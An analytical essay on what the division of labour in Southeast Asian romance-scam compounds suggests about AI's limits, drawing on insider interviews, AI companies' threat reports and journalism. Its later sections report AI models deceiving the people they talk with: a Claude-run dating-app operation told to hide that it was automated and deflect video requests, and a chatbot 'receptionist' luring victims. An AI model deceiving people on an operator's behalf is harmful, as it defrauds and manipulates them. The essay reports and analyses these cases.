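# What the work that fraud gangs still give to people says about the limits of AI

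## Why would the staffing of fraud say anything about AI?

Online fraud has a large workforce. UN Geneva's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026) cites credible estimates that at least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia, and some sources put the trade's worldwide revenue at about $64 billion a year. These operations also use artificial intelligence, for instance to translate messages and to put a false face on a video call, yet they still give a good part of the work to people. Some observers take the jobs that people have kept as a sign of what AI cannot yet do, above all pursue one goal for weeks. The staffing signal is this continued use of people, taken as evidence about AI.

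### One scam from start to finish

The most relevant fraud here is the romance-baiting scam, in which a stranger builds a friendship or romance with the victim online and then steers them into a fake investment. Its older and more common name, "pig butchering", compares the victim to a pig fattened before slaughter.

Suppose Martin, a divorced surveyor of 56, gets a message that seems meant for someone else. He says so, the sender apologises, and they start talking. Within a few exchanges she has learned what he does for a living, whether he lives alone and whether he has ever invested. At this stage, called first contact, the gang keeps Martin because he has savings and replies quickly. It would have dropped him within days if he had been poor or wary.

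"Elena" spends the next seven weeks building Martin's trust. She writes every morning and most evenings, and asks about his daughter's exams. She tells him she has a business, reveals her past a little at a time, and occasionally mentions an investment that went well. The person typing may be a young man who answered an advertisement for an office job abroad and now cannot leave the building. When Martin asks to see her, the gang arranges a short video call, using either a stand-in or software that replaces the caller's face with another.

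In the next stage, extraction, Elena introduces Martin to a trading site that the gang controls. His first deposit seems to grow, and he is able to withdraw a little. He puts in more, and then most of what he has. When he tries to take it out, the gang demands fees through the site, and after he pays them, Elena stops answering. By this time a more senior member of the gang has probably taken over the conversation.

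Martin's story follows the sequence that Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, pieced together from interviews with people who had worked inside such operations. They call the stages hook, line and sinker, which closely match first contact, trust-building and extraction. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) instead divides a fraud into a ping (cold outreach), a zing (an attempt to generate enthusiasm or panic) and a sting (the taking of money or valuable information). The ping and sting match first contact and extraction well enough, but the zing is a poor match for trust-building, because OpenAI applies its terms to scams in general, including ones that rely on fear of a sudden loss or on a group chat full of fake investors. Making someone panic can be quick, and it has little in common with seven weeks of good-morning messages. So evidence that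 AI helps with the zing is not yet evidence that AI does the trust-building.

Much of this work happens in scam compounds, guarded sites where many workers, often trafficked, run online fraud. Most are in Southeast Asia. Some are the size of a small town, with walls, barbed wire and armed guards, while others occupy a few apartments or part of a hotel. According to UN Geneva, managers at all of these sites control the workers by taking their passports and watching their movements. The compounds also divide the labour, with separate units to find targets, write scripts and move the money. If they didn't, nobody could tell from the staffing which tasks had stayed with people.

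### What AI would have to do

A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can write, translate and hold a conversation. ChatGPT and Claude are products built around such models. A language model by itself only responds to input. It could draft Elena's answer to a message from Martin, but somebody would have to paste the message in and send the answer.

An AI agent is a language model set up to act over many steps, with memory and tools, without a person approving each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, similarly defines an agent as pursuing goals "with little to no human oversight". An agent playing Elena would have to write first in the morning, remember the exams, notice when Martin was losing interest and decide when to bring up money.

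Doing all of that well for seven weeks might take long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue one goal through many steps that depend on one another, while keeping track of the situation and correcting errors. METR, which measures how AI agents do on tasks of different lengths, points out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one each. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair brings up a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. It is unclear whether a long chat with Martin is more like the maths problems or the debugging.

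### The inference, step by step

Set out in full, the reasoning from fraud to AI goes like this:

1. Fraud gangs seek profit and have few scruples.
2. They therefore hand AI whatever it does well.
3. So what stays with people is what AI does badly.
4. The tasks that stay with people are long and improvised.
5. So AI is weak at long, improvised work.

Hardly anyone would dispute that fraud gangs pursue money ruthlessly. A Thai survivor told UN investigators of a target of $9,500 a day in proceeds, with fines, beatings or sale to another compound for those who missed it. A bank may keep people in jobs that software could do because a regulator insists on it, or because it fears lawsuits or angry customers. A gang that tortures its own staff has no such reasons, so they can't explain why it still gives work to people.

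The second step has some support too. The researcher Ling Li, quoted in Ang's *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia’s scam complexes* (2025), says that AI already writes and sends the first-contact messages in some scam centres, so gangs clearly do use the technology where it suits them. But the step claims that they give AI whatever it does well, not just some of it. That requires gangs to notice what AI can do, to get and keep access to it, and to be better off using it. The third step depends on these conditions too, because if gangs leave even one task with people for some other reason, the fact that a person does a task no longer shows that AI would do it badly.

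The fourth step calls the work "long and improvised", but the two words describe different stages. Trust-building is long. Extraction is comparatively short, and it is the stage that, according to Gressel and colleagues, requires improvisation and a close reading of the victim's emotions. The last step then generalises from a few criminal jobs to a kind of work also found in research, management and law. Even if an agent failed as Elena, the cause might be that it flirted badly rather than that the relationship was long.

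Few people write the argument out like this, though pieces of it are common. *How Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams*, by the consultancy BCG, describes how a model able to plan and carry out a long sequence of actions over several days could run romance scams from end to end. BCG says current models "cannot do this quite yet", but will manage scams lasting a day or a week within one to two years if the trend continues. The staffing argument reverses this reasoning, inferring what AI can't yet do from the work that gangs still give to people. A blogger, Carrigan, asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether language models could replace scam cities, and it listed reasons why they could not, with emotional nuance at the top. The answer suggests that the inference is easy to make, though it isn't evidence about scam compounds.

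In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Schneier and Raghavan warned in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023) that one scammer with a language model could run hundreds or thousands of cons in parallel, at any hour and in any language. If they were right, a compound with hundreds of typists should have become outdated and needlessly expensive. Nearly three years later, UN investigators were still describing an industry with hundreds of thousands of workers. Something had held automation back, and the natural first guess is that the technology wasn't good enough.

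### Why forecasters want evidence of this kind

People who forecast AI usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world, and often seems to overstate its practical value. The report also notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which is another reason to distrust the scores.

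The trouble is worse for long tasks. METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent has a given chance of success. This is often misread as how long the agent can run unattended. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Those tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR calls them much "cleaner" than real paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score. A romance-baiting scam lasts for weeks or months and consists almost entirely of dealing with another person, and the money that arrives is a blunt measure of its success.

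The staffing of fraud seems to offer what benchmarks lack. Developers didn't design it as a test, so they couldn't train a model to pass it, and the people who decide which tasks go to AI stand to gain or lose by the decision. It also resembles the evidence that forecasters have been asking for. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who came third in a contest to predict AI progress over 2025, wants to track observed productivity gains, automated decisions inside companies and rigorous tests of real-world impact. A fraud gang is similar to a company, and its division of labour shows what its managers chose to automate. But outsiders can't see the managers' reasons for those choices.

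### Four explanations for a person at the keyboard

At least four explanations fit that result. The ability explanation is that AI cannot do the task well enough. The cost explanation is that human labour is cheaper than AI, whatever AI can do. The adoption explanation is that the operation has not yet reorganised, or cannot get dependable access to good models. The proof-of-person explanation is that victims want evidence that a real human is there, such as a live video call. Only the ability explanation leads to the conclusion about AI's weakness, and only if long, improvised work is what AI cannot do.

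Gangs may keep people on a task because AI can't do it well enough. It would support this explanation if victims lost interest, grew suspicious or refused to pay more often when an agent handled a whole stage of the scam than when a person did. It would also help if gangs moved tasks from people to software soon after a more capable model appeared at the same price as the old one. A gang's own abandoned trials would be better evidence than either, but gangs have no reason to publish them.

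The cost explanation depends on labour being cheaper than AI. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than paying an AI company for each use of its model. Yisroel Mirsky, who co-wrote the paper, told Greenberg (2026) in an interview for *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* that compounds also collect ransoms for these workers. If police raids made workers scarce and gangs responded by automating with models that were already on sale before the raids, cost would be the better explanation for why they had waited. The explanation would be hard to defend if gangs kept their typists after AI had become far cheaper than feeding and guarding them.

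If slow adoption explains why gangs still use people, automation should vary between gangs that have the same workers and models available. One gang would automate and prosper while another carried on as before, until it copied its rival. Gressel and colleagues suggest that syndicates may prefer a method that already pays well, or may be unable to reorganise thousands of people. Gangs may also lack reliable access to models. OpenAI bans accounts that it links to scam networks, so a gang that built its whole process on ChatGPT would risk losing it overnight. If gangs that ran downloadable models on their own machines automated more than gangs that rented models, that would suggest that limited access was holding back automation.

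If gangs employ people as proof-of-person, those people should cluster at the moments when a victim asks to see or hear someone, and be fewer where the work is all text. Compounds already advertise for such a role under the title "AI model", though the people who hold it are human. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026), which draws on an investigation by WIRED, reports that the advertisements mention around a hundred live video calls a day. Each call must therefore be brief, so the job reveals little about long-horizon agency. It may still reveal another limit of AI, since the gangs might not need a human caller if software could produce a convincing live one with nobody behind the face. The need for proof-of-person may therefore depend partly on what AI is able to do.

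Some observations fit more than one of the four explanations. A new model is often both better and cheaper than the one before, so either ability or cost could explain a burst of automation after its release. Different explanations may also apply to different parts of the same scam. Cheap labour could account for the typist who spends seven weeks as Elena, while a real gap in AI's ability accounts for the senior colleague who takes Martin's savings, and the woman on the video call is there because Martin asked to see a face. A headcount for the whole compound can't separate these explanations, so we need a list of who does each task and with what help from AI.

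## Who does what inside a scam compound?

Much of what outsiders know about the division of labour comes from people who have worked in compounds. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 of them. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking. The other 30 had senior or specialised jobs, including team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also spoke to five victims found through a Chinese peer-support group.

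### How the researchers found and questioned insiders

Nobody has a list of scam workers from which to draw a random sample, so Gressel and colleagues found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts in the field. They interviewed only people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to talk. To protect them, the researchers took notes during and just after each conversation instead of recording it.

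Two researchers then separately sorted some of the same interviews into themes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They talked through their differences and kept revising the themes until new interviews added nothing substantial. The high score means the researchers understood the interviews in much the same way, but it can't show whether the insiders remembered correctly or whether other insiders would have given different accounts.

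The sample also leans towards gangs that still use many typists, because a gang that had handed trust-building over to AI would have few trafficked typists to interview later. Trafficked workers can usually speak freely only after they get out, so their accounts also lag behind current practice. Both problems make interviews like these more likely to miss jobs that people no longer do. The senior interviewees partly make up for this, since an AI specialist would probably know about automation that a trafficked typist never saw.

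### One division of about 300 people

The study's main staffing figure, that 87% of staff worked on first contact and trust-building, comes from a single division of about 300 people in Myanmar. About 260 of them chatted with victims, and about 40 did everything else. The researchers worked out the division's structure from insiders' accounts, including floor plans sketched by trafficking survivors, and its human resources staff confirmed the staffing data.

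This is good evidence about that division but weak evidence about the industry. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites across Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, and a site can house several companies, each with divisions that run different scams. Evidence from one division therefore can't justify the claim in the paper's abstract that the 87% applies to scam labour in general.

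The figure combines first contact with trust-building, so it's unclear how many of the 260 maintained long relationships and how many sent opening messages to strangers. The remaining 13% includes upper management, money launderers and the people who run the technology, as well as specialists in extraction.

Individual accounts describe how some companies divided the work. One insider described a company of about 100 people in teams of 12. After training, newcomers joined a team that sent scripted messages. Team leaders watched them, answered their questions and reported disobedient workers for punishment. Another company had a "materials team", which supplied photographs to match whatever a worker had told a victim. If a worker claimed to be on a beach, the team could send a beach picture at once. Some of the team made these pictures with AI.

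Most low-level workers pass the conversation to someone more senior once the victim trusts them or has agreed to invest. The paper's table of themes counts 127 insiders who reported systematic hand-offs, though elsewhere the paper attributes this account to all 145. One worker did not know how the gang took the money, because the account went to another team once the relationship was stable. The person who asked about Martin's daughter's exams might never learn how much he lost. Most of the interviewees could therefore describe first contact and trust-building from experience, but may have known only second-hand how the money was taken.

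### What workers used ChatGPT for

The researchers added questions about AI to their later interviews, which covered 34 insiders. The paper dates these interviews to "since mid-2024" in one place and to late 2024 and 2025 in another. All 34 insiders said that ChatGPT was part of daily operations. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models, for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government.

Gressel and colleagues call a use of AI "routine" if at least 75% of these insiders (26 or more people) reported it, and "emerging" if fewer than 35% (11 or fewer) did. These are shares of interviewees, who may have come from far fewer compounds.

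Three uses of language models were routine:

- **Polishing.** Workers wrote a rough message and asked the model to rewrite it in a certain style, such as that of an upper-class professional.
- **Translation.** Workers could write to victims in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French. One who spoke no English preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because it could adopt different emotional tones.
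- **Drafting replies.** Workers pasted in the latest messages, or the whole conversation, and the model suggested an answer.

In each case the worker copied text into the chatbot and copied its answer back out, so a person still relayed messages between the model and the victim. But drafting takes over more of the job than translation does, because the worker no longer has to come up with what to say. A worker who edits every draft is using the chatbot as a writing aid, while one who always sends the first suggestion is doing little more than copying and pasting. The interviews don't show which was more common.

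The emerging uses went further. Some gangs had models generate many variations of the "wrong number" greeting, and some ran small trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. Managers also handed out collections of instructions that had worked well. One insider said that bots sent the greetings and people took over once somebody replied. Ling Li told Ang much the same about automated first contact, but Li is also one of the paper's authors, so the two accounts aren't independent.

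None of the insiders reported a gang that used AI for all of its trust-building, although the same researchers built an agent that kept up trust-building conversations for a week in a trial. The insiders did see more automation of first contact and the early part of trust-building over the previous year, so the division between human and AI work was already shifting within the trust-building stage.

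A separate account also describes a scam that was far from automated. In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025), a Kenyan named Okindo described being forced to work in a large room with hundreds of others at desktop computers. He said many of them used the free version of ChatGPT to write to Americans about fake cryptocurrency investments. Reuters could not verify all the details, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from the compound.

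### More than a hundred conversations a shift

A more recent account shows software much more involved. The Associated Press' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), from an investigation with the documentary series FRONTLINE, follows Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed there as Ella, a 28-year-old from Singapore, and had four days to make each victim fall in love. He told reporters that on a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles, while supervisors with electric batons walked among the desks.

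Records that Koorimannil smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in a month, in at least 17 countries. That is roughly 1,700 a day, many times the number he recalled chatting with on a shift, so most of them probably received little more than an opening message. He can't have given much attention to those he did chat with either, because even in a 16-hour shift, 100 people would get less than ten minutes each.

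It is hard to see how one man could have targeted a tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina without help. He worked through software built on American AI models, and told Associated Press, "Everyone is a robot there." Still, the gang had acquired and guarded him, and according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026), he was beaten for poor results. The gang apparently thought the software worked better, or at least more cheaply, with a frightened man at the keyboard.

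The four-day deadline is much shorter than the weeks or months of trust-building that Gressel and colleagues describe. AI may have let gangs work faster. Or this compound may have preferred many shallow relationships to a few deep ones, which would have made sense with so many targets. "In love" may also have meant only that a victim was keen enough to be worth more time. One worker's instructions can't show which explanation is right, but they are a reason to be careful about treating seven weeks with Elena as the standard length of the job.

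Koorimannil is one of many sources for the investigation. Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* lists tens of thousands of leaked files, photographs and videos, and interviews with 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers from 19 countries. The reporters also analysed some 200,000 internet connections from four compounds, but these identify only the companies that carried the traffic, not who was typing. Koorimannil gave his figure of 100 conversations from memory, while the 50,000 figure comes from records.

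The story appeared in June 2026, but the dates of his forced work are undisclosed, according to the AI Incident Database. He may have done it well before publication, perhaps while Gressel and colleagues were still interviewing. A difference between his account and theirs could therefore reflect different compounds rather than a change over time.

### The software that gangs buy

Koorimannil's software was called KT. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined KT and a second set of tools, 007TG, through their websites, their advertising and, where possible, their code. The work was for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies security threats and worked with the Associated Press. Scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had told the investigators what they used. The sellers presented both products as aids for Chinese businesses expanding abroad.

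KT puts a worker's social media accounts in one program and translates messages in more than 100 languages. It also stores the chats and can translate them into Chinese so that Chinese-speaking overseers can follow them. One of its four chatbots, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, helps the worker play a role. It stores facts the worker enters about a profession and suggests replies that fit. Someone who left school early could then pass as an engineer in a chat, so the gang would no longer need to find a worker with the right background.

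One of the 007TG programs comes closer to replacing the worker. It collects conversations from 15 platforms on a single screen, generates automated replies and suggests follow-up messages. It also tracks targets much as a sales team tracks customers, checks whether a colleague has already contacted them, and passes victims from one worker to another. Automated replies could in principle run a conversation unsupervised, but the company evidently expected people to remain involved when it advertised for an engineer to build the program in 2024. The advertisement asked for a way to send messages to "customer service" for a translation check before they went out.

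Other functions help managers monitor workers. A 007TG program takes random screenshots of employees' desktops and produces AI-generated reports on their behaviour, and the messaging program tracks emotional shifts in the replies from targets. Di Girolamo thinks that managers probably use this to judge whether workers are meeting their quotas. AI is doing part of the supervisor's job here rather than the typist's, and a gang would have no use for employee-monitoring software unless it expected to keep employing people.

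A list of features is weak evidence about daily work, though. A company selling to criminals has reason to exaggerate, and compounds may buy a program for its translation and never turn on the automated replies. Encryption also kept Di Girolamo from learning exactly which models the messaging program used. The company behind 007TG shut down in December 2025, blaming hackers, so part of a February 2026 report describes tools that were no longer sold.

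Some evidence suggests that the customers were real and successful. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* reports that scammers who bought the two sets of tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to TRM Labs' analysis of cryptocurrency payments. It is unknown how much they would have made without the software.

### Faces for hire

Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI and found that face-swapping on short "verification" video calls was already routine among them. One described an all-male team that shared a laptop with a face-swapping program, so several men could use the same invented person to deceive different victims. SecurityBrief Asia reports that some operations have dedicated "AI Rooms" for such calls.

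In all these cases the software changes how the caller looks, but a person still has to listen, react and keep to the story. The recruitment advertisements for "AI models" that Malwarebytes describes, from operations in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, also suggest that the gangs still need people for this work.

Some sellers offer people without any AI. Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* describes a Telegram advertisement for real women who will appear on calls with victims for a monthly subscription. The same analyst has seen "real and AI face models" offered to scam bosses for as much as $6,000 a month. Another advertisement, described in Frank on Fraud's *Beautiful Scammers For Hire. Will Travel Too*, also offers identity checks and meetings in person, which no face-swapping program can provide.

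Advertisements prove that someone is offering a service or a job, but they don't show how many people gangs hired, how the calls went or whether the sellers were honest. Sellers in this market may well be dishonest. We therefore know that the job exists, but we know very little about how many compounds have filled it.

### When AI helps a worker and when it replaces one

People and AI share most of these tasks. AI helps a worker if the worker still decides what reaches the victim, and replaces the worker on a task if messages go out and the conversation moves on without anyone's approval. By that standard, the automated greetings replace workers, while translation, polishing and face-swapping help them. Drafted replies also help, though less clearly so if the worker sends whatever the model suggests.

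AI can also remove jobs without taking over a task completely. Suppose a worker could manage 30 victims alone and 90 with AI. A gang with 9,000 victims would then need 100 workers instead of 300, even though a person would still take part in every conversation and build the victim's trust. The change would show up in the number of victims per worker, but nobody has published that number for the same compound at two different times.

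Instead of cutting staff, a gang could keep all 300 workers and pursue 27,000 victims, which would look like growth rather than automation. Koorimannil's huge list of targets and the continuing demand for workers both fit this possibility. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a scam network that used AI to help recruit workers by making images advertising jobs in Cambodia.

Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) found people at the keyboards, though it also quotes Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, who foresees a world where "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore".

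The table below lists the tasks. Its third column covers accounts published in 2026, some of which may describe earlier work.

| Task | Who did it in 2024–25 | Who does it in the latest 2026 reporting | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting workers | People, often through deceptive job offers | People, with AI-made advertisements in at least one network | Fair for that network, from OpenAI; little on how common it is |
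| Sending the first message | Low-level workers with scripts; bots in some gangs | Workers with software that can send and answer messages in bulk | Good that some gangs automate it; poor on how many |
| Translating and polishing | Workers using ChatGPT | Workers using programs with translation built in | Strong: Gressel and colleagues, Associated Press and Di Girolamo agree |
| Keeping up a persona | Workers with scripts, AI drafts and supplied photographs | Workers, with role-playing chatbots available | Good for 2024–25; for 2026, mostly the features of the software |
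| Building trust | Low-level workers, often with AI drafts; small trials of parallel chats | Workers, one of whom handled over 100 people a shift with AI | Good that people remain; poor on how much AI writes |
| Appearing on video | Workers or stand-ins, often with face-swapping | Hired callers, with or without face-swapping | Good that the job exists; numbers rest on advertisements reported by Malwarebytes and Frank on Fraud |
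| Extraction | Senior staff | Hired callers help to persuade victims; no sign that AI has replaced senior staff | Good for 2024–25, though often second-hand; thin for 2026 |
| Supervising workers | Team leaders and managers | Supervisors on the floor, with monitoring software available | Fair: one worker's testimony, plus software that Di Girolamo examined |

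## What do AI companies find when they investigate fraud on their systems?

Former scam workers can describe how they used ChatGPT, but their accounts don't show how much of each conversation it wrote. The companies that run the models are better placed to find out, because every request and reply passes through their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both publish threat intelligence reports, which cover misuse they found and stopped. Some describe a fraud in enough detail to show which steps AI ran alone, which it helped with and which people did themselves.

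In October 2025, OpenAI found that all the scam operations it had banned that year used AI mainly to do familiar work faster, and that most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. Some went further. One network, probably in Cambodia, pasted its targets' messages into ChatGPT and asked it to reply as an invented investment expert. Another filled a WhatsApp group with half a dozen fake investors and had ChatGPT translate their whole conversation from Chinese in one go. In both cases, a person apparently still passed the text from ChatGPT to the victims.

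### A writing service for romance scammers

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a bot on the messaging app Telegram marketed for romance scams. It had over 10,000 monthly users and offered several AI models. The operators advertised Claude as the "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies, while other models made pictures for fake profiles. The bot could write in several languages, for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea, and had replies suited to different stages of a scam.

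From what Anthropic describes, AI ran no part of these scams alone. A user might ask the bot to write a compliment for a potential victim, but then had to send it themselves. People also chose the victims, kept track of each relationship and decided when to bring up money. AI helped with writing, translation and pictures. Workers in compounds were using ChatGPT in much the same way at the time, but somebody had now turned the practice into a product, so a lone scammer could use it without instructions from a manager.

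The figure of 10,000 counts users of the bot, not users of Claude, and Anthropic doesn't say how many messages each of them requested or how many went on to defraud anyone. The figure does suggest that by mid-2025 many people wanted help with romantic messages but still expected to run the romance themselves.

### An AI receptionist and a human mentor

A Cambodian operation went further and let a chatbot talk to victims directly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) calls the operation "Date Bait". The gang bought social media advertisements for a fake dating and escort service, targeting young men in Indonesia.

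AI ran the first conversation alone. A man who clicked on the advertisement reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram. The gang had connected its own software to OpenAI's models, so nobody needed to copy text in and out of ChatGPT.

On Telegram, some of the receptionist's messages came from workers using ChatGPT and others were automated replies, though OpenAI doesn't give the proportions. The victim also saw a fake dating site with AI-written announcements congratulating customers who didn't exist.

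Once the receptionist had won the victim's trust, a human "mentor" took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to complete a series of paid "tasks", each more expensive than the last. Finally, the scammers invented further fees to collect one larger payment, which they called the "kill", and then blocked him.

People also ran the organisation, which had a Lead Generation department, a Reception Team and a Supervisor Team. ChatGPT translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. It also drafted daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and the sum the gang hoped to take, which the scammers worked out themselves.

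AI handled the shortest and most predictable conversation alone, and people became more involved as more money was at stake. The ability explanation fits this well, because a receptionist working through a menu needs little judgement. But a gang might have divided the work in the same way even if AI was only slightly worse than a person throughout, because a clumsy reply loses more when the mentor sends it to a man who is about to pay than when the receptionist sends it to one who has paid nothing. The gang may also have started by automating the early stages and not yet reached the later ones.

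Date Bait reveals little about long relationships. OpenAI doesn't report how long the conversations lasted, and it takes less persuasion to sell a man a cheap "VIP card" than it took to get Martin to hand over his savings. OpenAI also called the mix of manual and automated chat unusual. A second Cambodian network in the same report posed as law firms recovering money for fraud victims and used ChatGPT mostly for translation.

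### Still advertising for chatters

In mid-2026, at least one gang with ready access to ChatGPT was still looking for people to talk to victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July, describes a network in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet that ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams, often combining them. Some of the network's ChatGPT users carried on long romantic conversations under false identities.

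ChatGPT wrote and translated messages for this network, forged documents and produced a fake trading screen. OpenAI mentions no chatbot that dealt with victims by itself. People held those conversations, and to recruit more workers the gang used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, with flights, meals and work permits included. Gang members also kept records of workers' debts, fines and wage deductions, and some of their conversations referred to detention and escape attempts.

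The gang used AI to write its job advertisements, so ignorance of AI can't explain why it kept recruiting people. The need to prove that a real person is there doesn't explain it well either, if chatters mainly type. The remaining explanations are that AI can't do the work well enough, that it costs more than workers do, or that the gang has been slow to reorganise. OpenAI's account doesn't show which of these apply. If the gang also makes money from its workers' debts, it may recruit more people than its chats require.

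Eric Huber, who investigates such groups for TD Bank, came to a similar conclusion. At a security conference that August, he showed software that drafts replies for workers in scam compounds. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), Huber stressed that tools like this do not automate the scam but "help some poor person do the scamming".

### The dating apps where Claude did the talking

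The following month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a case that looks very different, labeled GTG-15001 in the company's numbering of groups that abuse its models. An app studio in China had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to play many of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people, and roughly 2.36 million messages.

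That is nearly 170,000 messages a day. A typist who sent one every 30 seconds through a 12-hour shift would send 1,440, so matching Claude's output would take about 117 typists working every day without a break. But each user received an average of no more than about 94 messages over the fortnight, or seven a day. Some users probably sent hundreds while others lost interest after a few, but Anthropic hasn't published the spread.

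Claude ran the personas without anyone approving their messages. The studio had instructed it to hide that it was automated, to put off requests for photographs or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and kept a record of users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

Real people appeared in the same feed, about one for every three AI personas, and users had no way to tell them apart. The studio recruited these people by invitation and paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. Anthropic says they were there mainly to make the apps seem authentic by doing things that Claude could not. A worker could take a live video call, for example, or follow a user on another platform from a real account.

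These workers also sent messages, but they hardly wrote any. A smaller model from another company proposed three replies, and the worker tapped one. That choice took priority over any automatic reply Claude was preparing, so Claude may have replied only when workers were slow or away. AI was technically only helping, but the workers contributed very little.

### Why this case turns the usual split around

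In the accounts from compounds, software greets strangers and people take over for the relationship. GTG-15001 reversed these roles. Claude carried on the conversation day after day, and a person stepped in briefly when a user wanted proof. *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, highlights the same reversal, describing the workers as verification points behind a large number of AI identities. The article is a commentary on Anthropic's findings, not independent evidence for them.

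The studio put its workers on calls and follows, which are short. If Claude had been unable to keep up a text conversation over several days, the studio should have put workers on those conversations instead. This makes it hard to infer from the staffing that AI is weak at long, improvised work.

The proof-of-person explanation predicts this pattern, and evidence from compounds points the same way. In *Gender, technology and trafficking in persons*, Lawler, Lyneham and Dowling (2026) drew on consultations with 86 officials, charity workers and others who know the region's scam centres, and on interviews with three survivors. They found that women disproportionately work as "models", who make video and voice calls to reassure victims and keep them in contact. Most of this evidence comes from people who have dealt with survivors, not from the callers. The researchers collected it between August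 2024 and early 2025, so gangs were using people to reassure victims well before Anthropic found the dating apps.

At least one of the callers who advertise for such work had evidently done it before. Frank on Fraud's *The AI Model That Scammed My Mom Wants A New Job* reports that the fraud analyst who writes the blog recognised a woman in a channel where scam bosses recruit. Two months earlier, she had been the face of an attempt to defraud the analyst's mother. Her year-long contract had ended, and she was asking for $5,000 to $6,000 a month.

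A limit of AI may explain why fraud gangs need a person to supply proof on a live video call. But following a user back on social media takes only a click, which software could make long before language models existed. The worker supplies an account that belongs to a real person, with friends and old photographs. A more intelligent model wouldn't have such an account either, although a patient operator might fake one. So the gangs' use of people to follow users back mostly reflects what users accept as evidence.

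When no worker was available for a video call, the studio's software could show the user a recording and pass it off as a live call. The recording was presumably less convincing than a live person, since the studio still paid workers to take calls.

Proof-of-person doesn't explain why workers were also paid for messages, which Claude could already produce in enormous numbers. Perhaps the studio wanted the person on the call to have taken part in the chat beforehand, so that they would know whom they were talking to. Or perhaps paying for messages kept workers in the app, ready for the next call. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but it would be useful to know, because these tapped replies are the only text work in the operation that still involved people.

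### Selling conversation instead of an investment

The apps made money differently from a romance-baiting scam. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, and users bought coins to refill it, so the studio earned a little each time someone paid to keep talking. It didn't need to persuade anyone to send their savings to a trading site, and Anthropic doesn't describe any attempt to do so.

The nearest comparison may be an older kind of dating site. The investigative journalism network ICIJ (2026) spoke to women who had paid for every text, emoji and video message on platforms run by the Social Discovery Group, such as AmoLatina. They said that attractive men who used the site for free had kept them engaged, with no prospect of a real romance. Customers of such a site pay for the pleasant conversation itself, whereas in Elena's scam weeks of unpaid conversation are preparation for one request.

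The scam needs a more reliable AI than the apps do. An AI that makes a serious mistake in one conversation out of ten could be good enough for the apps but useless for the scam. If a Claude persona on an app forgot the name of a user's daughter, the user might lose interest and swipe to the next profile. That profile would probably also be Claude, so the studio could still keep the customer. If Elena forgot Martin's daughter after six weeks, the gang might lose six weeks of work.

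The case is also a weaker test of whether an AI can pursue a goal over a long period, because the studio had fixed the stages in advance and Claude had to write plausible conversation to fit them. Anthropic's account doesn't show Claude deciding that a user needed a week without pressure, or working out why a user had gone quiet. It is also unclear whether any single relationship lasted the full two weeks.

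The studio also had an advantage over an ordinary gang because it owned the apps. It decided which profiles a user saw and could show him admirers who didn't exist. A scammer on WhatsApp controls only one side of a chat, and the victim can show that chat to a friend or look up the sender's number.

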